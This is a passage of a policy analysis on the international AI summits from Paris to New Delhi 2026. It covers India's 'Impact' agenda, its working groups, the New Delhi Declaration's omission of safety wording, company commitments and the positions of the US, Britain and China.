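Critics called the summit a wasted opportunity. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that the draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". EPC's *The Paris Summit*, a commentary from a Brussels think tank, similarly criticises the final version for lacking substantial safety commitments even though governments had just received the full International AI Safety Report. That criticism is hard to answer, because the organisers had the report and the Seoul promises to work from and could have added a few paragraphs on testing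 without removing anything about access.

The summit's defenders thought the earlier summits had been too narrow. An article from eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, called Paris a success for shifting attention towards innovation, development and the public good. Ray argues that developing countries had a role that was little more than symbolic at Bletchley but helped to design the new order in Paris. Current AI supports her case, since five of its nine founding members are in Africa, Asia or Latin America and the members have money to spend.

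The number of developing countries taking part rose between Bletchley and Paris, but by less than the totals suggest. Thirty-six of the countries that endorsed the Paris statement had not been among the original 28 at Bletchley, but 21 of them are EU members, which the EU had already represented there. Only four are African (Djibouti, Morocco, Senegal and South Africa), and two are Latin American (Mexico and Uruguay).

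Some of the summit's critics wanted a public-interest agenda and doubted that France was delivering one. Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, attended as delegates. They warned that the race to build AI was about to override the public interest, with companies and governments setting its terms in private. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a policy group, praised the energy observatory and the public-interest platform but still wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks. His position shows that a government could support both the public-interest and safety agendas. In Paris, India asked for affordable computing power but not for the results of safety tests, though it could have asked for both.

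## India's preparation of the New Delhi agenda

After the Paris summit, India had a year to prepare its own. Officials built the programme around what AI could do for poorer countries. One of the seven working groups dealt with safety, but neither of its two tasks involved examining unreleased models or setting risk thresholds.

### Why India chose "Impact"

The Indian government presented the summit's name as a move from promises to results. *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a briefing from the government's Press Information Bureau, describes the meeting as a "transition from dialogue to delivery". Officials wanted AI to produce measurable benefits in fields such as farming and health care. This aim favours projects with measurable benefits over work to prevent catastrophes, which has no measurable result when it succeeds.

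In a September 2025 speech quoted by Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, S. Krishnan of MeitY called AI "probably the last opportunity" for countries of the Global South, including India, to become rich "before they grow old". If he is right, slow adoption is itself a danger, and any rule that delays AI reduces growth. *Going Big on Applied AI*, a commentary from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, also links the summit's new name to large-scale use of AI in particular industries.

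### Three Sutras and seven Chakras

The organisers used Sanskrit terms for the parts of the agenda. Its three principles, People, Planet and Progress, were called Sutras, which are short sayings that serve as guides. "People" meant AI that respects rights and cultural diversity, "Planet" meant limiting AI's use of energy and other resources, and "Progress" meant growth that reaches poorer countries. The seven working themes were called Chakras, after the body's energy centres in Indian tradition.

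Each Chakra had a working group with an Indian head and foreign co-chairs. The list of co-chairs below is from *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, a feature by MP-IDSA, a think tank funded by India's defence ministry.

| Chakra | Task | Co-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Human Capital | Spread AI skills fairly and help workers change jobs | Philippines, Rwanda |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | Make AI work for people with disabilities, speakers of neglected languages and other underserved groups | Nigeria, Switzerland |
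| Safe and Trusted AI | Turn general principles into practical tools for safety and governance | Brazil, Japan |
| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | Develop AI that needs less energy and computing power | France |
| Science | Use AI in research and widen access to data and computing | Canada, Singapore |
| Democratising AI Resources | Make computing power, data and models affordable | Egypt, Kenya |
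| AI for Economic Growth and Social Good | Spread AI projects that have already worked | Indonesia, Netherlands |

The United States, China and Britain are not on this list, so other governments were leading the preparatory talks. This gave them influence over the agenda but not over the resources they wanted shared. Egypt and Kenya had good reasons to ask for cheaper computing power but had little of their own to offer. Any large commitment of computing power would have to come from the countries and companies that own the chips.

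More than 100 countries took part in the working groups, according to the Press Information Bureau, compared with the 28 that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The figure doesn't show how much each country contributed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reported that speakers at a dialogue in New Delhi before the summit described India as a bridge between advanced and poorer economies.

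The agenda also addressed India's domestic needs. For six of the seven Chakras, the Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) explains how the work would benefit India, such as by preparing its workers or giving its start-ups more computing power. Between October 2025 and January 2026, eight Indian states held conferences to collect examples of local AI use and ideas for the summit.

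### What India stood to gain

India's most obvious problem was a shortage of advanced chips. It imports the processors used to train large models, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export rules that would have limited how many of the most advanced chips India could buy. The Trump administration rescinded the rules within months, but Indian officials had seen how easily Washington could restrict the supply.

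In March 2024 the Indian cabinet approved about ₹104 billion (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. Its largest item was computing. The government subsidises access to private cloud companies' chips instead of buying most of the chips itself. In January 2025, IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* announced more than 18,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. A year later the total had passed 38,000, according to the Press Information Bureau. Users paid less than ₹100 (about $1.10) an hour, under half the usual price abroad.

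India's pool of 38,000 GPUs is valuable to a start-up or a university, but it is small by the standards of frontier developers. The GPUs are of several types and many users share them, whereas Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at once to train Llama 3.1 405B, the open model in the institutes' first joint test. India's limited computing power helps to explain the Chakra on efficiency. MP-IDSA wanted India to promote systems such as Kompact AI, which runs models on ordinary processors, because a country with few advanced chips gains most from models that don't need them.

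India had another reason to build its own systems, which was language. BHASHINI, a government translation platform, handles more than 36 languages in text and 22 in speech. Kisan e-Mitra, a voice chatbot that tells farmers about a state income scheme, works in 11 languages and answers over 20,000 questions a day. BharatGen, a publicly funded project, and start-ups such as Sarvam AI were developing larger Indian models. These projects also made India less dependent on foreign companies for public services, though most of the chips they ran on were still foreign.

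India had much to lose if AI replaced its programmers and call-centre workers. Its technology sector employs about six million people, and the Press Information Bureau put its projected revenue for 2025 at around $280 billion. Abhishek Singh, who runs the IndiaAI Mission, wanted frontier developers to share data with governments on how people use their models. Governments could then "align their approach towards skilling and reskilling", he told Transformer in *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*. Usage data can show that accountants are using a chatbot to prepare tax returns, but not whether an unreleased model would help someone attack a power grid.

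India also hoped to sell AI abroad. It already promotes its digital public infrastructure, shared public systems that other services can run on, such as the Aadhaar identity scheme and the Unified Payments Interface. GMF says that India used its G20 presidency in 2023 to make this idea a normal part of diplomatic language and might now do the same for applied AI. Singh told Transformer that the summit was partly about "projecting India as the service provider for AI for the whole world". The countries India speaks for are therefore also potential customers. Rwanda, for example, may want cheap Indian services but may also want to avoid becoming dependent on Indian companies instead of American ones.

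India still looked to US companies for investment. By the government's figures, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had announced investments of about ₹5.65 trillion (more than $60 billion) in the country. Some of this was for general cloud services, and Amazon's plans run to 2030, but the total is more than fifty times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. A government that depends on such investment has a reason to be careful about imposing new obligations on the investors. This may have been one reason for keeping rules voluntary, but no official said so.

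### The governance guidelines of November 2025

On 5 November 2025, MeitY published India's AI Governance Guidelines. Balaraman Ravindran, the computer scientist India had nominated to the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel, led the committee that drafted them. The committee saw no need yet for a separate AI law. It thought existing law could deal with many of the risks and that regulators could amend it where they found gaps.

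The guidelines have seven Sutras, which are separate from the summit's three. One is "innovation over restraint", which the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) presents as a main point in its summary. Rajeev Chandrasekhar had warned at Bletchley against letting innovation get ahead of regulation, but two years later his former ministry was putting innovation first.

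Companies would manage most risks through voluntary measures. The committee also favoured what Indian officials call a techno-legal approach, in which engineers build legal requirements into software. As an example, Ray cites India's personal data rules, which use "consent managers" to let people control who can see their records. Ravindran later explained in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026), a podcast interview with Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India, that the technology could not yet do this for AI on its own. The guidelines therefore also rely on self-regulation and incident reporting.

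The committee proposed a group to coordinate policy across government and a committee of experts to advise that group. It also wanted the IndiaAI Safety Institute to have enough resources to develop tests and draft standards. In February 2026, more than a year after the minister announced the institute, the Press Information Bureau still wrote that India "is establishing" it.

The guidelines call for a risk framework designed for India and based on evidence of actual harm. This makes sense for deepfakes, financial fraud or a medical system that works badly for rural patients, because officials can collect cases and see which groups suffer most. It is much less useful for a new biological weapon or a model that escapes human control, because governments need to act on those dangers before they have a record of cases. Viscount Camrose took a position similar to the guidelines' for Britain in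 2023, but Britain also had an institute testing models before release.

India was open to some binding rules. MP-IDSA notes that the government had proposed making social media companies label AI-generated content. This fits the concern with users and platforms that India had expressed since Bletchley. Officials were much more willing to regulate what platforms show Indian users than how developers train models.

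MP-IDSA recommended the same approach abroad. It argued that India should support voluntary frameworks and avoid international commitments that conflict with domestic law or that the country could not carry out. It also warned that rich states could use "responsible AI" as a "cover for technology denial", withholding advanced models from developing countries in the name of safety. The American chip rules make this worry reasonable. But vague standards make such abuse easier, and MP-IDSA asked for clearly defined thresholds instead of discretionary ones. By that argument, India had a reason to revive the work on risk thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul.

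### The Safe and Trusted AI group

Ravindran drafted the domestic policy and also led its diplomatic counterpart, the working group on safety. His co-chairs were Ambassador Garcia of Brazil and Yoichi Iida of Japan. Only governments and international organisations could join the group. On the Carnegie India podcast, Ravindran said that he and his co-chairs had agreed "from day one" that regulation should not stifle the adoption of AI.

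According to the Press Information Bureau (2025), the group held a closed members' meeting in Chennai in December 2025, alongside a public event on 11 December. The programme, CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI*, sets out work on an open collection of safety tools and on practical ways for developing countries to govern AI. It lists speakers from Anthropic, Microsoft and Britain's AI Security Institute, so companies could join the discussions without being members of the group.

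In December the organisers called the collection the "AI Safety Commons". By February it had become the "Trusted AI Commons", losing the word "safety" shortly after the institutes' network dropped it from its own name. Ravindran later said that "trust is broader than safety", because people must also see a system as safe. That may explain the change, though people can also trust a system that does not deserve it.

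The Commons is meant to make testing cheaper. *India AI Summit*, by the Indian policy research centre CPPR, describes it as a repository of benchmarks, auditing tools and methods for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). A hospital in Kenya that wants to use a foreign model could look there for a test in Swahili instead of paying someone to write one. But members did not commit enough money to develop new tests, so the Commons would begin by collecting existing ones. Ravindran said Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all supported the idea. They had little reason to object, since it would not require them to show anyone an unreleased model.

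Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that brings together companies and civil society, argued in *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India’s AI Impact Summit* that technical tools are necessary but too narrow. It said countries also need institutions and laws to make use of test results.

The group's second product became weaker during the preparations. A week before the summit, Abhishek Singh still described it to Transformer as a "global governance framework for AI". The group instead produced a guidance note listing issues that a national AI policy should cover, and 22 countries endorsed it. "This is not a framework," Ravindran said of the note. He started from a text that borrowed principles from the Indian guidelines. Like the guidelines, the final version covers skills and computing power as much as regulation.

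Ravindran said that almost none of the 22 countries would have supported a prescriptive note. That is probably true of detailed rules for national legislation, because the countries differ so much. But governments can be specific about dangers without prescribing laws, as India and Japan had been in Seoul. The working group could have built on the ministers' statement, for example by asking developers to share test results with the countries where they sell their models.

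### The BRICS statement of July 2025

India had meanwhile endorsed a different plan for governing AI. In July 2025, Modi and the other leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, met in Rio de Janeiro under Brazil's chairmanship. In a separate statement on the global governance of AI, they called for a system centred on the United Nations that would respect national sovereignty, reduce digital divides and help developing countries build their own capacity.

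Much of the BRICS leaders' position matches the New Delhi agenda. In both, India asked for wider access to AI and left governments free to write their own laws. The main difference is that the BRICS leaders wanted AI governance to run through the UN, whereas the summit series is outside it. India's working groups were to produce voluntary tools and advice, and Singh was negotiating directly with American companies over usage data.

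The two positions are compatible if the summits develop ideas that the UN later adopts. They also suited different partners. BRICS includes China and Russia but not the United States, so Indian diplomats could support a central UN role there without bargaining with Washington. In New Delhi they needed American companies to attend and hoped for an American endorsement. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that Washington opposes formal structures for global AI governance but may accept voluntary cooperation. Centring the summit on the UN would have made American support harder to get.

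The BRICS statement would not have given India better oversight of frontier AI in the short term. It did not set up a body to test models, and the countries behind it had no authority over American developers. China had authority over its own developers, but the statement did not require it to let other members examine them.

### Neglect of frontier risk or a fairer agenda

Several people who work on AI governance thought India was trying to do too much. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, told Transformer that he feared a "dilution of what was started at Bletchley". He said a good consultant would advise choosing one or two of the seven Chakras. Singh rejected the criticism. He said the safety of frontier models would "remain on the table", but "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park". He added that, over two years, "the worst has not come true".

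Two years without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the next generation of models, because the models of 2023 could do much less. Shortly before Singh's interview appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic had both said that their newest models might pose serious dangers, a possibility they had earlier been able to exclude. Ray, who was sympathetic to India's aims, had argued months earlier that safety should be part of every Chakra. Her example was an AI adviser for small farmers. A system trained to be right on average may give a confident forecast in an unusual year, and a farmer who follows it could lose the whole crop.

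Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that Western states and large companies have written most of the rules for AI and often ignored poorer countries' priorities. They point out that only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet. A summit only about frontier models leaves out most of what those countries' governments need to decide. *India’s opportunity as a Rule-Shaper on Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Indian foreign policy magazine India's World, describes one end of the global debate as "elite safety concerns" and urges India to find a path that "bridges trust with development".

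Some safety advocates accept part of this criticism. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society told Transformer that their field had not done a good job of including the Global South, "which is a flaw". Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, agreed. She and her partners planned to launch a research network on AI safety at the summit, which suggests that they wanted to broaden the debate about safety rather than curtail it.

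Ravindran went further and denied that India had neglected safety. In the podcast, he said that more than 60 per cent of the summit's discussions were about "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". This figure doesn't show how much attention safety received, because a session on cheap computing would count towards it. He also argued that opening a meeting in the Global South with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk" would have been the wrong approach when AI could improve basic health care and schooling, though he gave no basis for that number. His point about how to open the meeting is stronger, but it doesn't explain why the working groups' tasks included so little on frontier risk.

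Lucia Velasco, who co-wrote the 2025 memo on the summit series, defended a broad agenda on more practical grounds, asking what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country that has no advanced AI. She and her co-authors proposed a small group for frontier safety and a wider one for the public benefits of AI. India was well suited to host the wider meeting. But no small group was handling frontier safety for all the countries concerned, and the small session on testing at Bletchley had left India out.

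India's agenda corrected an imbalance in who led the work and whose problems received attention. It could have done so without retreating on frontier risk, which matters a great deal to a country that runs identity checks and payments for hundreds of millions of people on digital systems. By June 2026, new models could find and exploit software flaws on their own. Ravindran told Nidhi Singh that India had to rely on "someone else's frontier model" to find the flaws in its systems first. He was unsure whether Indian models could do the work, "because we did not focus on this at the beginning".

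## The New Delhi summit of February 2026 and its declaration

The fourth summit closed on 20 February 2026. The next day India published a declaration endorsed by the United States, China, the United Kingdom and more than 80 other countries, a longer list than at any earlier summit. The declaration does not contain the word "safety". India's supporters see the number of endorsements as a diplomatic success, while critics think so many governments could agree to the declaration because it required so little of them.

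### Who came to New Delhi

India opened the event to the public, and estimates of attendance vary widely. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, puts it at about 600,000. The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy, estimates more than 500,000, and Brookings estimates 300,000. Even the lowest figure is far above the thousand or so participants in Paris, although many visitors presumably came for the exhibition rather than the diplomacy.

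About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*, and Singh and colleagues count 22 heads of state or government. The presidents of France and Brazil and the leaders of Spain, Bolivia, Mauritius and Sri Lanka attended. But attendees told NBC News that they saw fewer of the top officials and executives who make policy than at earlier summits (*India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, 2026). Brookings called the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

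The summit's dates overlapped with Chinese New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, raised this at the summit, according to Alanoca and Okolo. She also noted that civil society groups had no place in the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the big AI companies attended. Students could get into the exhibition more easily than into any previous summit, but campaigners could not question the companies in the main discussions.

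Modi addressed the leaders on 19 February, the summit's fourth day. He said AI should serve a global common good, according to The Statesman's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026). The declaration opens with a Sanskrit principle meaning "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". Hosting gave Modi his best chance yet to revive his 2023 request for protocols for testing frontier AI, but the declaration contains nothing like it.

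Other speakers were more worried about dependence on foreign technology. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral AI, said that every government and hospital using AI needed access to "the turn-on and turn-off button", as Nolan (2026) reports in the Fortune article *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Mensch has a commercial interest in this argument because he sells an alternative to American models. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian who sells no such alternative, told the magazine that countries which can't trust a partner should prepare a "Plan B". Many Europeans had lost trust in Washington over President Trump's efforts to acquire Greenland. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked for a global fund on AI with a target of $3 billion, more than seven times what Current AI had started with in Paris.

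### Ninety countries on the list

Observers had expected the declaration on Friday, 20 February, but it came out late on Saturday. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the state broadcaster, reported 88 endorsements. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics and information technology minister, said these were from 86 countries and two organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala endorsed the declaration after the summit, bringing the total to the 91 reported in Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration*.

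The list that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the declaration now has 92 entries: 90 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency). Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus the two organisations, apparently counting the organisations twice.

The table compares this list with those from the earlier summits. It leaves out organisations and New Zealand's late endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration. The European Union endorsed all five texts.

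| Text | Countries | Of Bletchley's 28 | African | Latin American and Caribbean | India | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 | 28 | 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul leaders' declaration | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul ministers' statement | 27 | 25 | 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement | 58 | 22 | 7 | 4 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
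| New Delhi Declaration | 90 | 26 | 12 | 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

More developing countries endorsed the declaration in New Delhi than in Paris. The 27 EU members, which had inflated the Paris total, all endorsed again, so they explain none of the growth since. The number of African countries rose from seven to twelve, and the number from Latin America and the Caribbean more than tripled. Russia, which had missed both Bletchley and Seoul, also endorsed.

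Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the New Delhi declaration's list of endorsers. Türkiye had not endorsed the Paris statement either. Nigeria's absence is more surprising, because it co-chaired India's working group on inclusion and had endorsed a text at each of the three earlier summits. Every other country that co-chaired a working group endorsed the declaration. South Africa, which endorsed the Paris statement, is also missing. A country may be missing because its government objected, or only because an official did not reply in time.

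### A declaration without the word "safety"

The declaration is under a thousand words long and has a section for each of the seven Chakras. In most sections the countries recognise a goal and then "take note" of something a working group produced. They take note six times in total. In diplomatic language, taking note of a document means acknowledging that it exists without approving its contents.

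The words "risk", "safety" and "frontier" do not appear in the declaration as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, and the countries do not mention governance, regulation or human rights. "Voluntary" appears ten times and "non-binding" three times. Press summaries made the declaration sound stronger than it is. Nolan, for instance, lists ethical safeguards and transparency among the declaration's aims, but neither "ethical" nor "transparency" appears in the text.

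The section on security starts from the idea that AI must be "secure, trustworthy and robust" before people will trust and benefit from it. The countries say "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They then recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest".

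The countries do not explain what they mean by security. It could mean protecting an AI system from hackers or protecting people from the system, and these require different measures. A bank that encrypts its chatbot's data has dealt with the first problem, but not with a model that helps criminals break into the bank. The countries also do not say who should deepen their understanding, or how. Bengio presented the new International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, but the declaration does not mention it. Of the five forms of coordinated oversight, the declaration barely includes shared science, and it approves of voluntary company measures without naming any.

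Officials settled this wording before the summit began. The title of the Council of the EU's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026) indicates that in mid-January the European Commission was planning to enter talks on the declaration. By 10 February EU governments had a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), whose security section already had its final wording. After that, officials corrected some grammar and spelling and filled in the names. An earlier version would show whether somebody removed a reference to safety during the talks or India never proposed one.

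### The wording on frontier risk since Bletchley

At each summit the governments wrote something different about the dangers of the most capable models and what developers should do about them.

| Text | Dangers named | What governments said about developers |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of control | They have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing |
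| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Models that help non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, or that evade human oversight | Governments have a growing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of their models |
| Paris, 2025 | Threats to "information integrity" | Governments "note" the voluntary commitments that companies made earlier |
| New Delhi, 2026 | "Potential security aspects", with no examples | Governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" |

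Singh and colleagues count 15 uses of the word "safety" in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul leaders' declaration, six in the Paris statement and none in the New Delhi Declaration. Such counts can mislead, because the Paris statement has almost nothing on dangerous models despite its six mentions. A more useful comparison is how an official could use each text. An Indian regulator who wants a foreign developer to accept outside tests can cite the ministers' statement from Seoul, but if the regulator cites the New Delhi Declaration, the developer can reply that the governments had its own voluntary measures in mind.

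The New Delhi Declaration doesn't refer to any of the earlier summit texts, though they still stand. This matters most for countries that joined late. Going by the original lists, 41 of the 90 endorsers, including Russia, Egypt, Bangladesh and Colombia, had never accepted either the Bletchley or the Seoul wording, individually or through the EU. By endorsing the New Delhi text, they joined the summit series without agreeing that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm.

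### The Trusted AI Commons and the Charter on access

The working group on safety contributed the Trusted AI Commons, the shared collection of testing tools. Its framework starts from the problem that governments broadly agree on principles for responsible AI but many lack the means to apply them. CPPR describes the proposed solution as an open, "federated" repository, meaning the resources stay at several institutions rather than in one central store.

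The countries recognise "the development of" the Commons in the declaration and call it voluntary and non-binding. They give no budget, operator or deadline for it. The Indian government's list of outcome documents, IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, includes the framework, which is a plan for the collection rather than the collection itself. *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026), an article in the Indian weekly Organiser, mentions a separate document on protecting children from AI-related harm.

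The working group that Egypt and Kenya co-chaired produced the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which contains the access agenda. According to podcast notes from the Carnegie Endowment, the organisers deliberately did not start from the positions of the leading AI countries. They held consultations and bilateral talks, and repeatedly heard the same complaints: a few countries hold most of the computing power, good data is hard to get, and poorer states depend on foreign platforms.

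In response to these complaints, the Charter sets out a voluntary framework to promote access to basic AI resources and support local innovation. Because it is non-binding, it cannot commit nations to much, though the Asia Group writes that it commits them to expanding affordable access. According to Singh and colleagues, only 25 countries and international organisations endorsed it, compared with 92 for the declaration. The other governments took note of it. By then India had chaired the Global Partnership on AI, co-chaired one summit and hosted another, but no country with plenty of chips had promised in the summit declarations to share them.

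A third product, the Global AI Impact Commons, collects examples of successful AI projects, with their costs and staffing needs. One entry describes Adalat AI, a system for Indian courtrooms that African countries with a similar common-law tradition are now piloting. Singh and colleagues want the collection to include failures as well, and they warn that it will become unreliable unless somebody pays to maintain it. Carnegie India helped build it, so Singh and colleagues have reason to want it to succeed. It is probably the most immediately useful of the three products for a government choosing software, but it doesn't address the dangers of an unreleased model.

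### What the companies promised

Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February. Singh and colleagues count thirteen companies. The Asia Group names eleven of them:

- United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI
- Canada: Cohere
- India: BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket

No Indian company had made the Seoul commitments, so the four Indian names are new. There is no Chinese company among the eleven.

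The first commitment is to study how people use AI and publish anonymous, aggregated figures by the next summit. Abhishek Singh of MeitY had asked for this usage data beforehand. The companies may report their progress through the Hiroshima AI Process, a disclosure scheme that the G7 started and the OECD runs.

The second is to improve tests of how well models work in different languages, cultures and everyday uses. Companies and governments are to work together on datasets and benchmarks for languages that existing tests neglect. The companies keep "flexibility" in choosing their tools and methods, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

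Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome this promise as a "massive step forward" but explain why a company could keep it without achieving much. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one existing test. Translating an English test doesn't solve this. Tuberculosis is much more common in India than in the West, so a translated American health test may leave out questions an Indian patient would have about symptoms and treatment. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues want local experts to help write the tests, independent evaluators to run some of them, and companies to publish the results.

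Multilingual testing could also improve safety, since the institutes' joint tests had usually found weaker safeguards outside English. But the companies promised to examine how effective their models are, which need not include testing safeguards. For example, a developer can check whether its chatbot gives a farmer good advice in Hindi without checking whether it refuses Hindi requests for help making a weapon.

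Unlike the Seoul commitments, the New Delhi ones set no point at which a company must hold back a dangerous model. Companies that made the Seoul commitments are still supposed to keep them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risks, told Nolan that "any commitments at all" were a good sign, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

The promises have produced few visible results so far. Anthropic announced at the summit that it would develop locally relevant tests with three Indian organisations, including Adalat AI. No joint progress report seems to have appeared since, and the companies have until the Geneva summit to publish their usage figures.

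### Why the United States could endorse the text

Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, led the American delegation. On 20 February, a day before the declaration came out, he told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, White House). He argued that AI governance had to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He also said that prioritising AI for one's people did not mean joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed national self-determination.

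The United States endorsed the non-binding New Delhi declaration. The wording made this easy. The declaration doesn't mention global governance or the United Nations, and the countries promise to respect national sovereignty. It also omits "inclusive" and "sustainable", two words in the title of the Paris statement that the Americans had reportedly disliked.

Some of the declaration's text even resembles the American position. Kratsios said that the public would trust AI only if "regulatory and non-regulatory policy frameworks" protected the public interest, and the declaration supports appropriate policy frameworks in similar terms. He was talking about laws that Congress might pass for Americans, and the declaration leaves each government free to read the phrase as referring to its own domestic laws.

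On the day of Kratsios's speech, the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the EU's support as a commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". The declaration therefore had the support of both the EU, which wanted more global governance of AI, and the United States, which rejected it completely.

Brookings sees the American endorsement as a possible sign that Washington will accept voluntary cooperation even though it opposes new international bodies. The endorsement may also reflect relations with India, the host. The United States was signing a technology agreement with India that week, so refusing the declaration would have been awkward, and endorsing it required no concessions. Neither explanation suggests that the United States had become more willing to let other countries examine American companies' models.

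Kratsios also argued that policy focused on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. Expensive rules can favour large companies that can afford lawyers. But a rule that applied only to frontier developers would not affect an Indian start-up with a small model, and sharing safety test results with India would not stop anyone there from using the model. His argument is much stronger against broad rules for all AI than against the testing that ministers had discussed in Seoul.

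### American exports and the Pax Silica group

The delegation had come to sell American technology. Kratsios told governments that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best technology available, rather than waiting until they could build everything themselves. His government would help them buy the American "stack", meaning the chips, data centres, cloud services and models that AI depends on. White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) sets out the offer:

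- The National Champions Initiative would build a partner country's leading AI companies into the American package.
- A new branch of the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers to help public services use AI.
- Several American agencies would provide finance, alongside a new fund at the World Bank.
- The US standards agency, NIST, would help to develop common standards for AI agents.

This offer gives developing countries part of what they had asked for at the summits, since money and skills are major obstacles for them, and the government making it has the means to deliver. But owning a data centre doesn't entitle a country to see how a developer tested the model that runs in it. A government would control its buildings and perhaps its data, while the developer would still decide how to train the next model and when to stop supporting the old one. Kratsios also mentioned American open-weight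 models, which would give the buyer more control.

He also said that more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms are outside the United States, a figure that middle powers might find useful. American companies clearly need foreign users, but it is less clear how much bargaining power this gives any one country, because many users pay nothing and the companies could lose a small market without much harm.

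On 20 February India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to make supplies of critical minerals, chips and AI equipment less dependent on China. Its members already included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel. The Asia Group reports that Vaishnaw signed for India, with the American under secretary of state Jacob Helberg and the ambassador, Sergio Gor. Nolan describes this as a significant warming of relations after a dispute over India's purchases of Russian oil. A year earlier Washington had been planning to limit India's supply of advanced chips, so membership has obvious value for the access agenda.

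An addendum, the US–India AI Opportunity Partnership, affects oversight more directly. According to The Asia Group, both governments pledged AI rules that put growth ahead of restriction. India already favoured such rules at home, and it has now told the US government, which has authority over most frontier developers, that it intends to keep them. If an Indian regulator later wanted to hold back an American model until it had seen the safety tests, American officials could cite this pledge to object.

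In *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, Ramya Chandrasekhar and Renata Ávila (2026) see Pax Silica as a stark example of a familiar bargain, in which Global South countries offer their resources, land and populations to help others expand AI. The Asia Group thinks India is hedging instead of taking sides, and points to India's separate mineral deals with Argentina, Chile and Zambia. Only seven months earlier, India had joined China and Russia in endorsing a UN-centred plan for AI through BRICS, which supports the Asia Group's view.

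### Britain and China

Britain's endorsement is hard to reconcile with its reasons for refusing the Paris text. It complained that the Paris text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. The New Delhi Declaration doesn't mention global governance, and its security section doesn't name any threats.

Britain may have endorsed the declaration because the United States did too this time. Both had refused in Paris, where the British government denied that it was following the United States. Its reversal in New Delhi, on a weaker text, makes that denial less convincing. But Britain may instead have decided that safety work was better done elsewhere, through its AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report that it had just published. It also had good reasons to avoid offending India. Middle powers that wanted stronger wording on testing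 again had no public support from Britain, the government with the most experience of testing.

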